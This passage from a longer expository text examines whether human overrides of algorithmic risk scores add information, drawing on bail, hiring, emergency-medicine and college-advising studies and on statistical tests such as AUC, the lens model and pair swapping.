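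The researchers measured this with a *receiver operating characteristic* curve, which plots the share of reoffenders above each cutoff against the share of non-reoffenders above it. The ACLU also used the area under the curve (AUC) to test the Allegheny tool. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half.

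Suppose three people who go on to reoffend are rated high, high and medium, and three who don't are rated medium, low and low. There are nine ways to pair a reoffender with someone who doesn't reoffend. The reoffender has the higher rating in eight pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 8.5/9, or 0.94. If an assessor raises one of the low-rated people to high, the AUC falls to 0.72. If she raises the medium-rated reoffender to high instead, the AUC rises to 1.

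The AUC depends only on the order of the levels, so it would have stayed the same if assessors had moved everyone up by one level. General caution therefore can't explain the result in Ontario, and the problem was which people the assessors chose to move.

Overrides that lower the AUC can still reflect real information about the people moved. When an assessor moves someone up one level, the AUC gains half a point for each non-reoffender in the old and new levels if that person reoffends, and loses half a point for each reoffender in them if he doesn't. (These points are then divided by the number of possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender.) So moving a small group up helps only if its members reoffend more often than the people in the two levels taken together. Suppose the medium and high levels are the same size, and 30% of medium-rated people and 50% of high-rated people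 reoffend. The group must then reoffend at a rate above 40%. If its rate is 35%, the assessors did spot people who were riskier than their level suggested, but raising them to high made the ranking worse.

To find out whether Ontario's assessors had extra knowledge, one would have to compare the people whose levels they raised with others who had the same original score. The drop in the AUC is a good reason not to let assessors raise levels as freely as they did, but it can't be used to tell whether they had such knowledge.

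*An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory-Ontario* (2014), a master's thesis on the same number of Ontario cases, found that the adjusted levels predicted most kinds of reoffending less well than the original ones. Among violent and sexual offenders, the adjusted levels were slightly better at predicting sexual crimes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Assessors were especially likely to raise the levels of sexual offenders, so some may have been guarding against a rare and serious crime that a general scale isn't designed to identify.

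Supervision could also make the overrides look worse than they were. If a higher risk level brings closer supervision, and that prevents some crimes, the people whose levels assessors raised will commit fewer crimes than they would have at their original levels.

### What a model of the judge leaves out

Psychologists have an older method, the *lens model*, for separating what a person knows from how well she uses it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann et al., 2013) illustrates it with a study of doctors who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each would live. The researchers could then compare those estimates with how many months the patients survived.

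The analyst fits two weighted sums to the same recorded facts. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the judge will say. The judge's accuracy then splits into two parts:

*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | Correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes |
| *Re* | Correlation between the outcomes and the model of the outcomes, or how predictable they are from the recorded facts |
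| *Rs* | Correlation between the judge's forecasts and the model of the judge, or how consistently she weighs the recorded facts |
| *G* | Correlation between the two models' predictions, or how well her weights match the right ones |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two models miss |

The part with *G* is the accuracy that comes from weighing recorded facts, and the part with *C* is the accuracy that comes from anything else. *C* is positive if, for example, a doctor tends to give patients who outlive the model's prediction longer estimates than her usual weights would produce. She may be noticing something that isn't in the record.

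A judge can have knowledge of this kind and still be less accurate than the model of the outcomes. Suppose *Re* is 0.6, *Rs* is 0.8, *G* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.1. The recorded facts contribute 0.43 to the judge's correlation with the outcomes and her extra knowledge contributes 0.05, for a total of 0.48. The model's correlation is 0.6, and she would need a *C* of 0.35 to match it.

Kuncel and colleagues reported that *C*, the measure of insight, is typically zero or very small. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found that people's judgments were fairly accurate on average. If both findings are right, nearly all of that accuracy comes from facts a formula could have used.

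People can know more than a low *C* indicates. If a judge is inconsistent, the model of her judgments misses her random errors along with any real insight, and those errors weaken the correlation. Badly measured outcomes also weaken it, and Kaufmann and colleagues complain that earlier meta-analyses didn't properly correct for measurement error.

*C* can also be positive when the judge has no private information. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "a fever matters only in patients over 70". A doctor who follows that rule will predict better than the sum using two facts in the record, and a better formula would remove her advantage.

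### Swapping forecasts within pairs

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that doesn't depend on the choice of formula. If two people have identical recorded facts, any algorithm that uses only those facts must give them the same forecast. If an expert gives the people in such pairs different forecasts, and gets them the right way round more often than chance would explain, she must be using information beyond those facts.

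The test goes as follows:

1. Pair up cases with the same recorded facts, using each case only once.
2. Work out the expert's total error on the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are. Then work out the total error again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled forecasts do at least as well as the real ones, treating ties as half.

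Suppose an expert forecasts the outcomes of two cases with the same recorded facts. If she relied only on those facts and luck, she could just as easily have given each case the other's forecast, so swapping the forecasts shouldn't make her less accurate on average. If randomly swapping forecasts within such pairs almost never matches her actual accuracy, that is strong evidence that she had other information.

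With yes-or-no forecasts, most pairs don't count in the test, because swapping the expert's forecasts for two people changes the number of errors only if both the forecasts and the outcomes differed. Suppose a college asks its staff to predict which of its current trainees will finish, then pairs up trainees with identical forms. In eight pairs, the staff predicted that one trainee would finish and the other wouldn't, and exactly one of them did. If the staff named the right trainee in all eight, swapping the forecasts would have added errors in every pair. The chance of this without private information is (½)⁸, or 1 in 256. The chance of getting at least seven right is 9 in 256, about 3.5%, and the chance of at least six is about 14%.

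A small institution may have too few pairs to rule out luck. With only four that matter, chance alone would produce a perfect record 1 time in 16.

Exact matches also become rare when a model has many inputs. The tester can pair people who are merely similar, but then the expert may be responding to a recorded difference between them. The tester can instead pair people with the same score, which tests whether the expert adds anything to that particular model. Managers often want to know this, but a positive result might mean only that the model makes poor use of facts it already has. Alur and colleagues also suggest training one model on the recorded facts and another on those facts plus the expert's forecast, then comparing how well they predict new cases.

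### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues tried their test on 3,617 patients who arrived with bleeding in the stomach or bowel at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. Guidelines recommend a risk measure called the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted.

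The researchers treated admission as a forecast of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
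|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Using the score would produce far more correct decisions than the doctors made, but the doctors were plainly trying not to send home anyone in danger. Admitting only patients who score above 2 would avoid about 400 needless admissions but miss roughly 30 more patients with bad outcomes than the doctors did. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss someone, so it's only arguable that the score is more accurate.

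The pair test used 1,000 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair had the same nine facts. In 44 pairs, a swap would change the number of errors. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those and the wrong one in 2. When the researchers matched as many patients as possible, they got 1,808 pairs, 265 of them imperfect matches, and the count was 66 to 4. With only 100 pairs it was 5 to 1, which could have been luck.

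This result holds no matter how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a healthy one, because in each of the 42 pairs, a swap would turn two good decisions into one missed patient and one needless admission.

The doctors may have known whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and they may not be in the patient's records, but a doctor can ask. In that case, the hospital could add the question to its admission form and use the answer in a new score. So a positive result doesn't mean that only doctors can use what they know.

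The 42-to-2 result also doesn't mean that the doctors' knowledge is worth much. If someone had tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 pairs, we'd expect about 40 more wrong decisions among the 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. Replacing the doctors' choices with a rule of admitting patients who score above 2 raises the share of correct decisions by 11 points. So the result doesn't justify letting doctors overrule the score whenever they like.

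Admission can also affect what counts as a bad outcome. If a bleeding patient is admitted and a specialist treats him urgently, the treatment counts as a bad outcome. If he is sent home with the same bleed, it counts only if he dies or is readmitted within 30 days. Some patients presumably recover at home from bleeds that a hospital would have treated. This would bias the pairs in the doctors' favour even if the doctors were guessing.

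Alur and colleagues point out two facts that reduce the problem. Emergency doctors didn't usually decide who needed urgent treatment, since a specialist did that later, and the researchers could see readmissions. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for forecasts that influence the outcome, and it's hard to say how much of the 42-to-2 result such influence explains.

### Advisers who try to change the outcome

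College advisers deliberately influence students' outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the pair test to a trial at Georgia State University that began with the students who entered in 2016. The trial randomly assigned 520 students to intensive advising and 517 to the usual kind. Advisers in the intensive programme regularly reviewed students' degree plans, used software that flagged students at risk, and decided what help to offer. Over the years, five advisers logged 5,269 meetings. They recorded the advice they gave by choosing from a list of 20 kinds, and sometimes added comments.

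The researchers asked whether students who looked alike in the data but received different advice later had different results. Removing students with missing data left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. The researchers swapped advice within pairs of similar students in the same term and looked for links with both better and worse results, because an adviser who seeks out struggling students will give more advice to students who go on to do badly. Five kinds of advice were linked to results at a statistically significant level.

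| Advice | Result | Direction | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | More likely | 0.040 |
| Make an appointment | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Less likely | 0.040 |
| Correct the course schedule | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Less likely | 0.050 |
| Deal with problems progressing towards the degree | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Less likely | 0.050 |
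| Follow a recommended schedule | Staying enrolled the next term | More likely | 0.040 |

All five passed the usual 0.05 threshold, some only just. The researchers had corrected for the 40 tests they ran on each outcome, which makes the results more believable. But they found no significant links between advice in the first year and results four years later.

These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted". I would treat this as an upper limit for those five kinds, because a link for schedule corrections in general doesn't show that advisers used special knowledge in each one.

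The researchers set a demanding standard for expert targeting. The advice has to help, the adviser has to give it because of information the algorithm doesn't have, and that information has to be what makes the advice especially helpful. They give the example of a student whose medical condition prevents her from walking far. Her adviser works out a schedule with classrooms close together, and she gets good grades, whereas another student might have gained nothing from the same schedule.

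They then prove that records of advice, results and the algorithm's inputs can't establish this kind of targeting on their own. Advice and grades may be correlated because the advice changes the grades, or because a family emergency both lowers a student's grades and prompts the adviser to step in. A case of each kind can produce exactly the same data. So when students who were told to make an appointment got worse grades, the advisers may have been finding the students in trouble, or the advice may have done harm. The first explanation is far more likely, but the test can't rule out the second.

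Some correlations between what advisers do and whether students stay enrolled may have nothing to do with the advisers' judgment. Students who intend to come back next term have more reason to ask which courses to take, so recommended schedules would be correlated with staying enrolled even if advisers gave one to everybody who asked.

Another doubt is that some of the advisers' apparent expertise may come simply from reading up-to-date transcripts. Apart from the term, the matching used only what the university knew when students enrolled, such as high-school grades and test scores. An adviser who reacted to a student's failing grades from last term would therefore seem to have information unavailable to the algorithm, although those grades were in the university's computers.

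Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of the advisers' comments and found that advisers considered personal circumstances, money troubles and how engaged a student seemed. This makes it plausible that advisers were using facts that weren't in any database. But comments were optional, and they can't show that the advice worked.

The trial does show that the programme as a whole helped. After four years, students in it had earned about six more credits and their grade average was 0.16 points higher, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the wider trial to find significant benefits. The trial randomised who entered the programme but not who received each kind of advice, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the software, the advisers' knowledge or more attention. To find out, a college could let advisers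 choose which students in one group get a session on degree planning, give the same number of sessions to randomly chosen students in another group, and compare the two groups' results.

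## Testing past overrides when outcomes are known only for those chosen

A training programme never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have finished the course, and a court never learns whether a man it kept in jail would have come back for his hearing. These are *selectively observed outcomes*, meaning that the decision about a case determines whether anyone sees the result. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the cases with known results are therefore not a random sample of all the cases.

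To judge whether an override was worthwhile, an institution needs to know how the displaced case would have turned out, but it never sees that outcome.

### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The obvious substitute for the displaced applicants' unknown outcomes is to compare the exceptions with people who had the same scores as the displaced but kept their places. Suppose a model gives each of 100 applicants a 60% chance of finishing a programme, and it is right about them as a group, so 60 would finish if the programme admitted them all. Staff keep 60 of the 100 and give the other 40 places to exceptions, 20 of whom finish. The exceptions will look better or worse in this comparison depending on which 40 applicants the staff displaced.

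| Whom staff displaced | Finishers among the 60 who stayed | Displaced who would have finished | How the exceptions' 50% looks | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker applicants | 42 (70%) | 18 (45%) | 20 points worse | Two more graduates |
| Mostly stronger applicants | 30 (50%) | 30 (75%) | Just as good | Ten fewer graduates |

When staff displace weaker applicants, the average quality of those who stay rises, so the people staff chose instead look bad by comparison even though the programme gained. The same comparison hides the damage when staff displace stronger applicants, because the average falls.

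The model's forecast for displaced applicants can be wrong for a similar reason, since it is based on past applicants whom staff admitted. If staff have always picked the more promising of two people with the same score, perhaps because of something they noticed at interview, the model's data come mostly from promising people, and it will overestimate how well the others would do.

If the programme assumes nothing about the 40 people displaced, anywhere from none to all of them might have finished. The 20 graduates among the exceptions could therefore mean anything from a gain of 20 graduates to a loss of 20.

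### Judges in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) made this problem prominent with a study of bail. The study used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and built an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Judges had released 48.5% of the people the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

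That much comes from the records, but nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who heard similar cases. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and asked what would happen if a court jailed the riskiest of them until it matched the strict judges' jailing rate. The outcome is known for everyone left free, because a lenient judge had released them.

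The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth, and they had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number of defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut failures by 32.9%. Many of the extra people the strict judges jailed were low risks, so greater caution alone doesn't explain their choices.

A bolder estimate is that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people. Doing so would mean releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed at first that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed them because of something missing from the records, the estimate is too optimistic. The researchers tried fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden facts and got broadly similar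 results.

### Forty exceptions in the training programme

Suppose that over two years the programme's staff admit 40 applicants with a predicted 40% chance of finishing in place of 40 with a predicted 60% chance. Of the 40 admitted, 20 finish. The model predicted that 16 of them would finish, and that 24 of the people they displaced would have. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the overrides were informative but not worthwhile, because they left the programme with four fewer graduates.

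With 40 cases, neither conclusion is safe. If each exception really had a 40% chance, the number of finishers would vary by luck with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 3.1.

The result is four above the prediction, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Staff with no information would get 20 or more finishers about 13% of the time. The shortfall against the displaced applicants is just as uncertain, because if the exceptions each had a 60% chance of finishing, 20 or fewer would finish about 13% of the time. The result is therefore compatible both with staff who have no information and with staff whose choices are as good as the applicants they displaced.

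To work out how many exceptions the programme needs, let *p*₀ be the predicted rate and *p*₁ the true rate that it wants to be able to detect. Then

*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The programme needs about 190 exceptions to detect a rise from 40% to 50%, about 47 to detect a rise to 60%, and about 760 to detect a rise to 45%.

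At 20 exceptions a year, reaching 190 takes more than nine years, and by then both the staff and the course will have changed. The programme can reach that number sooner by pooling everyone's exceptions, but the result will then apply only to the staff as a group.

Even 190 exceptions would show only whether the staff had information, because a larger sample wouldn't show how the displaced applicants would have done. That requires evidence about people the institution didn't choose. Researchers have found such evidence in hiring and bail by using differences between decision-makers.

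### Hiring against a test at fifteen firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The data supplier didn't let them name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Turnover was very high. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and one in six left after a month, although firms paid for several weeks of training.

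The firms gradually introduced an online test with questions about technical skills, personality, reasoning and how the applicant would handle situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate potential) and 20% red (low potential). The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

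Locations started using the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes in tenure at places that had just adopted it with changes at places that hadn't yet. Among almost 266,000 hires, workers hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. So the colours contained useful information, and at least some managers used it.

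The researchers then looked at how often managers went against the test. They grouped the applicants whom one manager was considering at one location in one month, and called this a pool. Within each pool they counted every pair in which the manager hired someone with a worse colour and left out someone with a better one:

(yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)).

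A manager with more greens has more opportunities to pass one over, so the *exception rate* is this count divided by the largest count the manager could have reached while hiring the same number of people. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for four jobs, and the manager hires two greens, one yellow and one red. She hired the yellow over the three rejected greens, and the red over those three greens and the two rejected yellows, which makes eight pairs. Hiring both reds and two yellows would have produced the maximum of 22 pairs, so her exception rate is 8/22, or 36%.

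Exceptions were common, with an average rate of 22% across nearly 3,700 pools. Some managers made them much more often than others at the same location, and the main test uses this difference.

A manager who overrules the test only when she has good information should get *better* hires the more often she does it, because each exception replaces someone with a worker she correctly expects to stay longer. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, her hires stayed about 6% less time. By their estimate, a firm staffed by managers who rarely made exceptions would keep workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who often did. (They compared the 10th and 90th percentiles.)

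Introducing the test also helped less where exceptions were frequent. It lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### Checking for harder applicant pools

Managers who made many exceptions might have had a harder time filling jobs. If the local green applicants are unusually weak, or keep turning down offers, a sensible manager hires yellows, and those workers may leave quickly because the job is unattractive to everybody.

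Hoffman and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing managers at the same location. They also adjusted for local unemployment, trends at each location, the number of applicants, the share the manager hired, and the shares rated green and yellow. These adjustments barely changed the result, but they can't account for differences among applicants with the same colour.

The lack of data on who received job offers is a bigger problem, because a yellow hired after every green had said no would count as an exception. The pattern held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which covered 84% of hires. This makes it less likely that managers had run out of greens, although greens in those pools could still have turned down offers.

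One check uses applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later. Sometimes a manager hired a yellow and, in a later month, hired a green who had been in the same pool. If the manager's first choice was right, the yellow should have stayed longer. The greens stayed 4% longer, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer when managers had first chosen a red. The greens they had passed over and later hired stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer.

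This comes close to comparing an exception with the case it displaced, but only for displaced applicants who were eventually hired. Managers may have had better reasons for passing over green applicants they never hired than for passing over those they hired the next month. Some green applicants may also have been unavailable at first, though the researchers found no link between such delays and how good a worker turned out to be.

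Managers may also care about more than tenure, and might knowingly hire someone who will leave sooner but work faster. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some of their staff, 62,427 people in total, and managers who made more exceptions didn't hire faster workers. The estimated effect on speed was slightly negative, and the margin of error allowed at most a trivial improvement. This is decent evidence that managers weren't trading tenure for speed, but it doesn't cover accuracy, patience with customers or getting on with colleagues. Such qualities could matter much more in more complicated jobs, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to skilled work or teams.

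The study is better evidence about whether exceptions were worthwhile than about whether they were informative. Managers may have chosen yellows who stayed longer than most yellows but still left sooner than the greens they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistaken beliefs. That conclusion is consistent with managers also having some useful information about applicants.

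The researchers also did not observe what would happen if managers made no exceptions. Managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but a small number of well-chosen exceptions might still be better than always following the colour ratings. To find out, a firm would need to compare managers' hiring with hiring by the test alone.

### Measuring bail judges against an algorithm

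Angelova and colleagues made that kind of comparison for bail. They studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

In each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the arrest score was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation, and did so in 18% of all cases. They released 54% of the people recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

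Some of those overrides may reflect only leniency. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people could follow the algorithm's ranking and move the cutoff to release more of them. To set leniency aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge does worse if a larger share of the people she released fail to appear in court or are arrested again before their cases end, either of which the researchers call *misconduct*.

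Court records include outcomes for the people judges released, but not for everyone the algorithm would have released, because judges jailed some of the people with low scores.

### How they filled in the missing outcomes

The solution depends on how the court assigned cases. It ran day and night with judges on a rota, so which judge a defendant got depended on when the police brought him in. Among people who arrived in the same kind of shift at the same period, the choice of judge was close to random, and the defendants each judge saw were alike on every characteristic in the data. The researchers could then proceed as follows:

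1. Choose a score, and take every defendant at or below it. The missing number is the share of this group who would commit misconduct if the court released them all.
2. For each judge, work out what share of the group she released, and what share of those people committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, with the share released along the bottom and the misconduct rate up the side, and fit a line through them.
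4. Read the line at the point where a judge would release 100% of the group.
5. Repeat this for other scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.
6. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, allowing for luck.

Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of their defendants, and 12%, 13% and 13.5% of the people they release commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending the trend to 100% release gives a misconduct rate of 14%. This works because the judges had similar defendants. If one judge's defendants were more likely to commit misconduct than another's, the trend would reflect differences between the defendants as well as between the judges' decisions.

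For defendants whom the algorithm would release, the actual line reached 13.8%. For all defendants it reached 14.7%.

Some judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the line needed little extrapolation. An institution where every decision-maker turns away half of the people at a given score would have to extrapolate much further, and one with only two admissions officers couldn't fit a useful line.

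### Nine judges in ten

On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They first circulated these figures in 2023 and repeat both percentages in the abstract of the journal version.

The 90% is an estimate for the group, and it depends on how one corrects for luck. Without a correction, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was substantially lower. The correction pulls noisy individual results toward the average, and since the average judge did worse than the algorithm, some judges who appeared to beat it are now estimated to have done worse. This is reasonable, and a second method that makes weaker assumptions gave 92%. But the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the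 share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly range from almost none to about a fifth.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release. If a judge released people by lottery, their misconduct rate would match that of all defendants, which is 14.7% based on the line. The people judges actually released had a rate of 15.9%. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, since its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97%. The gap between the two rates isn't much larger than the uncertainty in the 14.7%.

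Releasing everyone would increase the total amount of misconduct, even though the rate would fall, because more people would be free. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among them was 15.9%, so there were about 13 cases for every 100 defendants. If the court released all 100, there would be about 15.

Differences between judges seem to be real, because they persist in a way that luck alone wouldn't. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into earlier and later halves. If the earlier cases predicted that a judge would do one point worse than the algorithm, the judge did about 0.7 points worse in the later cases.

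### What set the better judges apart

Most individual estimates were too noisy to rank the judges, so the researchers divided them into two groups. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous because it includes judges who were probably a little worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the low-skill judges had 3.5 points more.

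The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores. They didn't differ clearly in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that difference was barely significant and the only significant one among eight traits, so it could easily be chance.

Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. For example, each was about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than others with the same score. To look for differences beyond those inputs, the researchers used them to model each group's decisions, then released defendants in the order the model predicted. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever made the high-skill judges depart from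 their usual pattern was helping. When Kleinberg and colleagues tried the same exercise in New York, the model beat the actual judges by a wide margin.

Several clues suggest what the departures were about:

- Low-skill judges were much less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people whose reports listed warning signs, such as a threat to a victim, that did predict it.
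- Low-skill judges reacted to news about other people. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while he was out on bail, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate hardly moved.
- Low-skill judges were about ten points more likely to demand money bail. High-skill judges were more likely to require treatment for drugs or alcohol, or supervision.

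The researchers also asked judges what they considered important when deciding whether to impose money bail, and 28 replied. High-skill judges said they gave less weight to demographic facts, mainly the defendant's race, and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford. With so few replies, the difference over demographic facts falls just short of statistical significance, and judges may not describe their own thinking accurately. But the answers are consistent with the finding that judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

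The difference in release conditions makes it less clear what a judge's "skill" consists of. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a better record even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. That would still be good judging, but part of her advantage would come from the help people get after release. A hospital or college that wanted to copy her success would need to copy that help as well as her choices about whom to release.

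### What the bail result rests on

The near-random assignment of judges is essential, and the records support it. The other assumptions are harder to check.

One assumption is that the fitted line gives the right answer at 100% release. Angelova and colleagues tried a more cautious version that stopped at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the few defendants she still jailed. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Ignoring how judges were assigned, and allowing for the jailed defendants all behaving well or all behaving badly, would put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. So nearly all of the precision comes from comparing judges who saw similar defendants.

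Another assumption is that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. This is far more plausible for bail in this city than for sentencing in Virginia, where judges could properly show mercy to the young. The law required the bail judges to consider only facts relevant to misconduct. They might still have cared more about violence than about missed hearings, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

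Judges might also have favoured some defendants for reasons the law doesn't allow. When the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Leniency toward young people, for example, therefore can't fully explain the poor results. Sympathy for circumstances missing from the records, such as a sick child at home, remains a possible explanation.

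The share of judges who beat the algorithm also depends on how good the algorithm is. The city's tool was a simple points system, and 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated model built from the same inputs. Some of the 10% who beat the original tool may therefore have done so partly because it was crude.

### The average override and one person's record

Both studies are discouraging about overrides in general, but they answer different questions.

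| | Hoffman and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few | Each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate |
| Evidence about people not chosen | Some applicants whom managers passed over and hired later | Outcomes under judges who released almost everyone |
| The average override | More exceptions went with shorter tenure, but nobody measured a policy of no exceptions | Judges' choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have |
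| A particular person's overrides | A high exception rate is a reason to look closer | A minority beat the algorithm, but most individual estimates are too noisy to identify them |
| Whether frequent overriders did worse | Yes | No clear link |

The last row bears on whether to judge people by how often they override. In the hiring firms, more frequent overriding went with worse results. Among the bail judges, the good and the bad overrode about equally often, so a supervisor could not have used frequency to tell them apart. The bail result seems the safer guide to a new setting, since frequency can be a useful sign only where someone has already shown that it goes with worse results.

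Drawing a firm conclusion about one person takes a lot of data. The average bail judge decided about 610 cases and, at the average rate, made about 110 overrides, which was still too few to show confidently whether most judges did better or worse than the algorithm. A staff member in the training programme who makes five exceptions a year would need more than twenty years to make that many. If the model predicted that two of her five would finish, her manager would learn almost nothing about her judgment from seeing either one or three finish.

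## Deciding who may override, how often and in which direction

An institution has to decide who may override the ranking, in which cases, how often, and whether they may move cases up, down or both. It can't wait twenty years to find out which staff have good judgment. These rules also change what staff risk by departing from the ranking, and fear of blame may lead them to override or follow it for reasons unrelated to the case.

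### Who may override

The natural policy is to give more freedom to people whose past overrides turned out well. The bail study gives this policy some support, since judges who did better than the algorithm in their earlier cases tended to do better in their later ones. But those judges had each decided hundreds of cases, so the finding may not apply to people with shorter records.

Suppose 20 staff members each make 10 exceptions for applicants with a predicted 40% chance of finishing, and none of them has useful information beyond what the model uses. Each has about a 5% chance of seeing seven or more of their applicants finish, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is about 68%. If the manager then lets that person override at will, she is rewarding luck, and she should expect four of that person's next ten exceptions to finish.

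A better estimate pulls each person's record toward the average:

estimated rate = average + *w* × (own rate − average),

where *w* is the variance in people's true success rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose the average is 40% and true rates vary between staff with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten exceptions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 15.5 points, so *w* is 0.29. Someone with seven successes out of ten then has an estimated rate of 49%, well below the 60% of the applicants she displaces. If she had 70 successes out of 100, *w* would be 0.81 and her estimated rate 64%. The 10-point spread is a guess that a small programme can't check, but any reasonable figure gives a short record little weight.

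Seniority is no substitute for a long record, because experience did not clearly distinguish the better bail judges from the worse.

The alternative is to let anyone propose an exception and have a colleague who hasn't met the applicant approve it. The programme can then judge kinds of reason instead of people, by pooling every exception that staff made because of, say, a change in working hours. Decisions take longer this way, and the colleague may approve the reasons she finds persuasive. But the programme gets usable evidence much sooner, and the manager doesn't have to work out who makes the best exceptions from a handful of cases.

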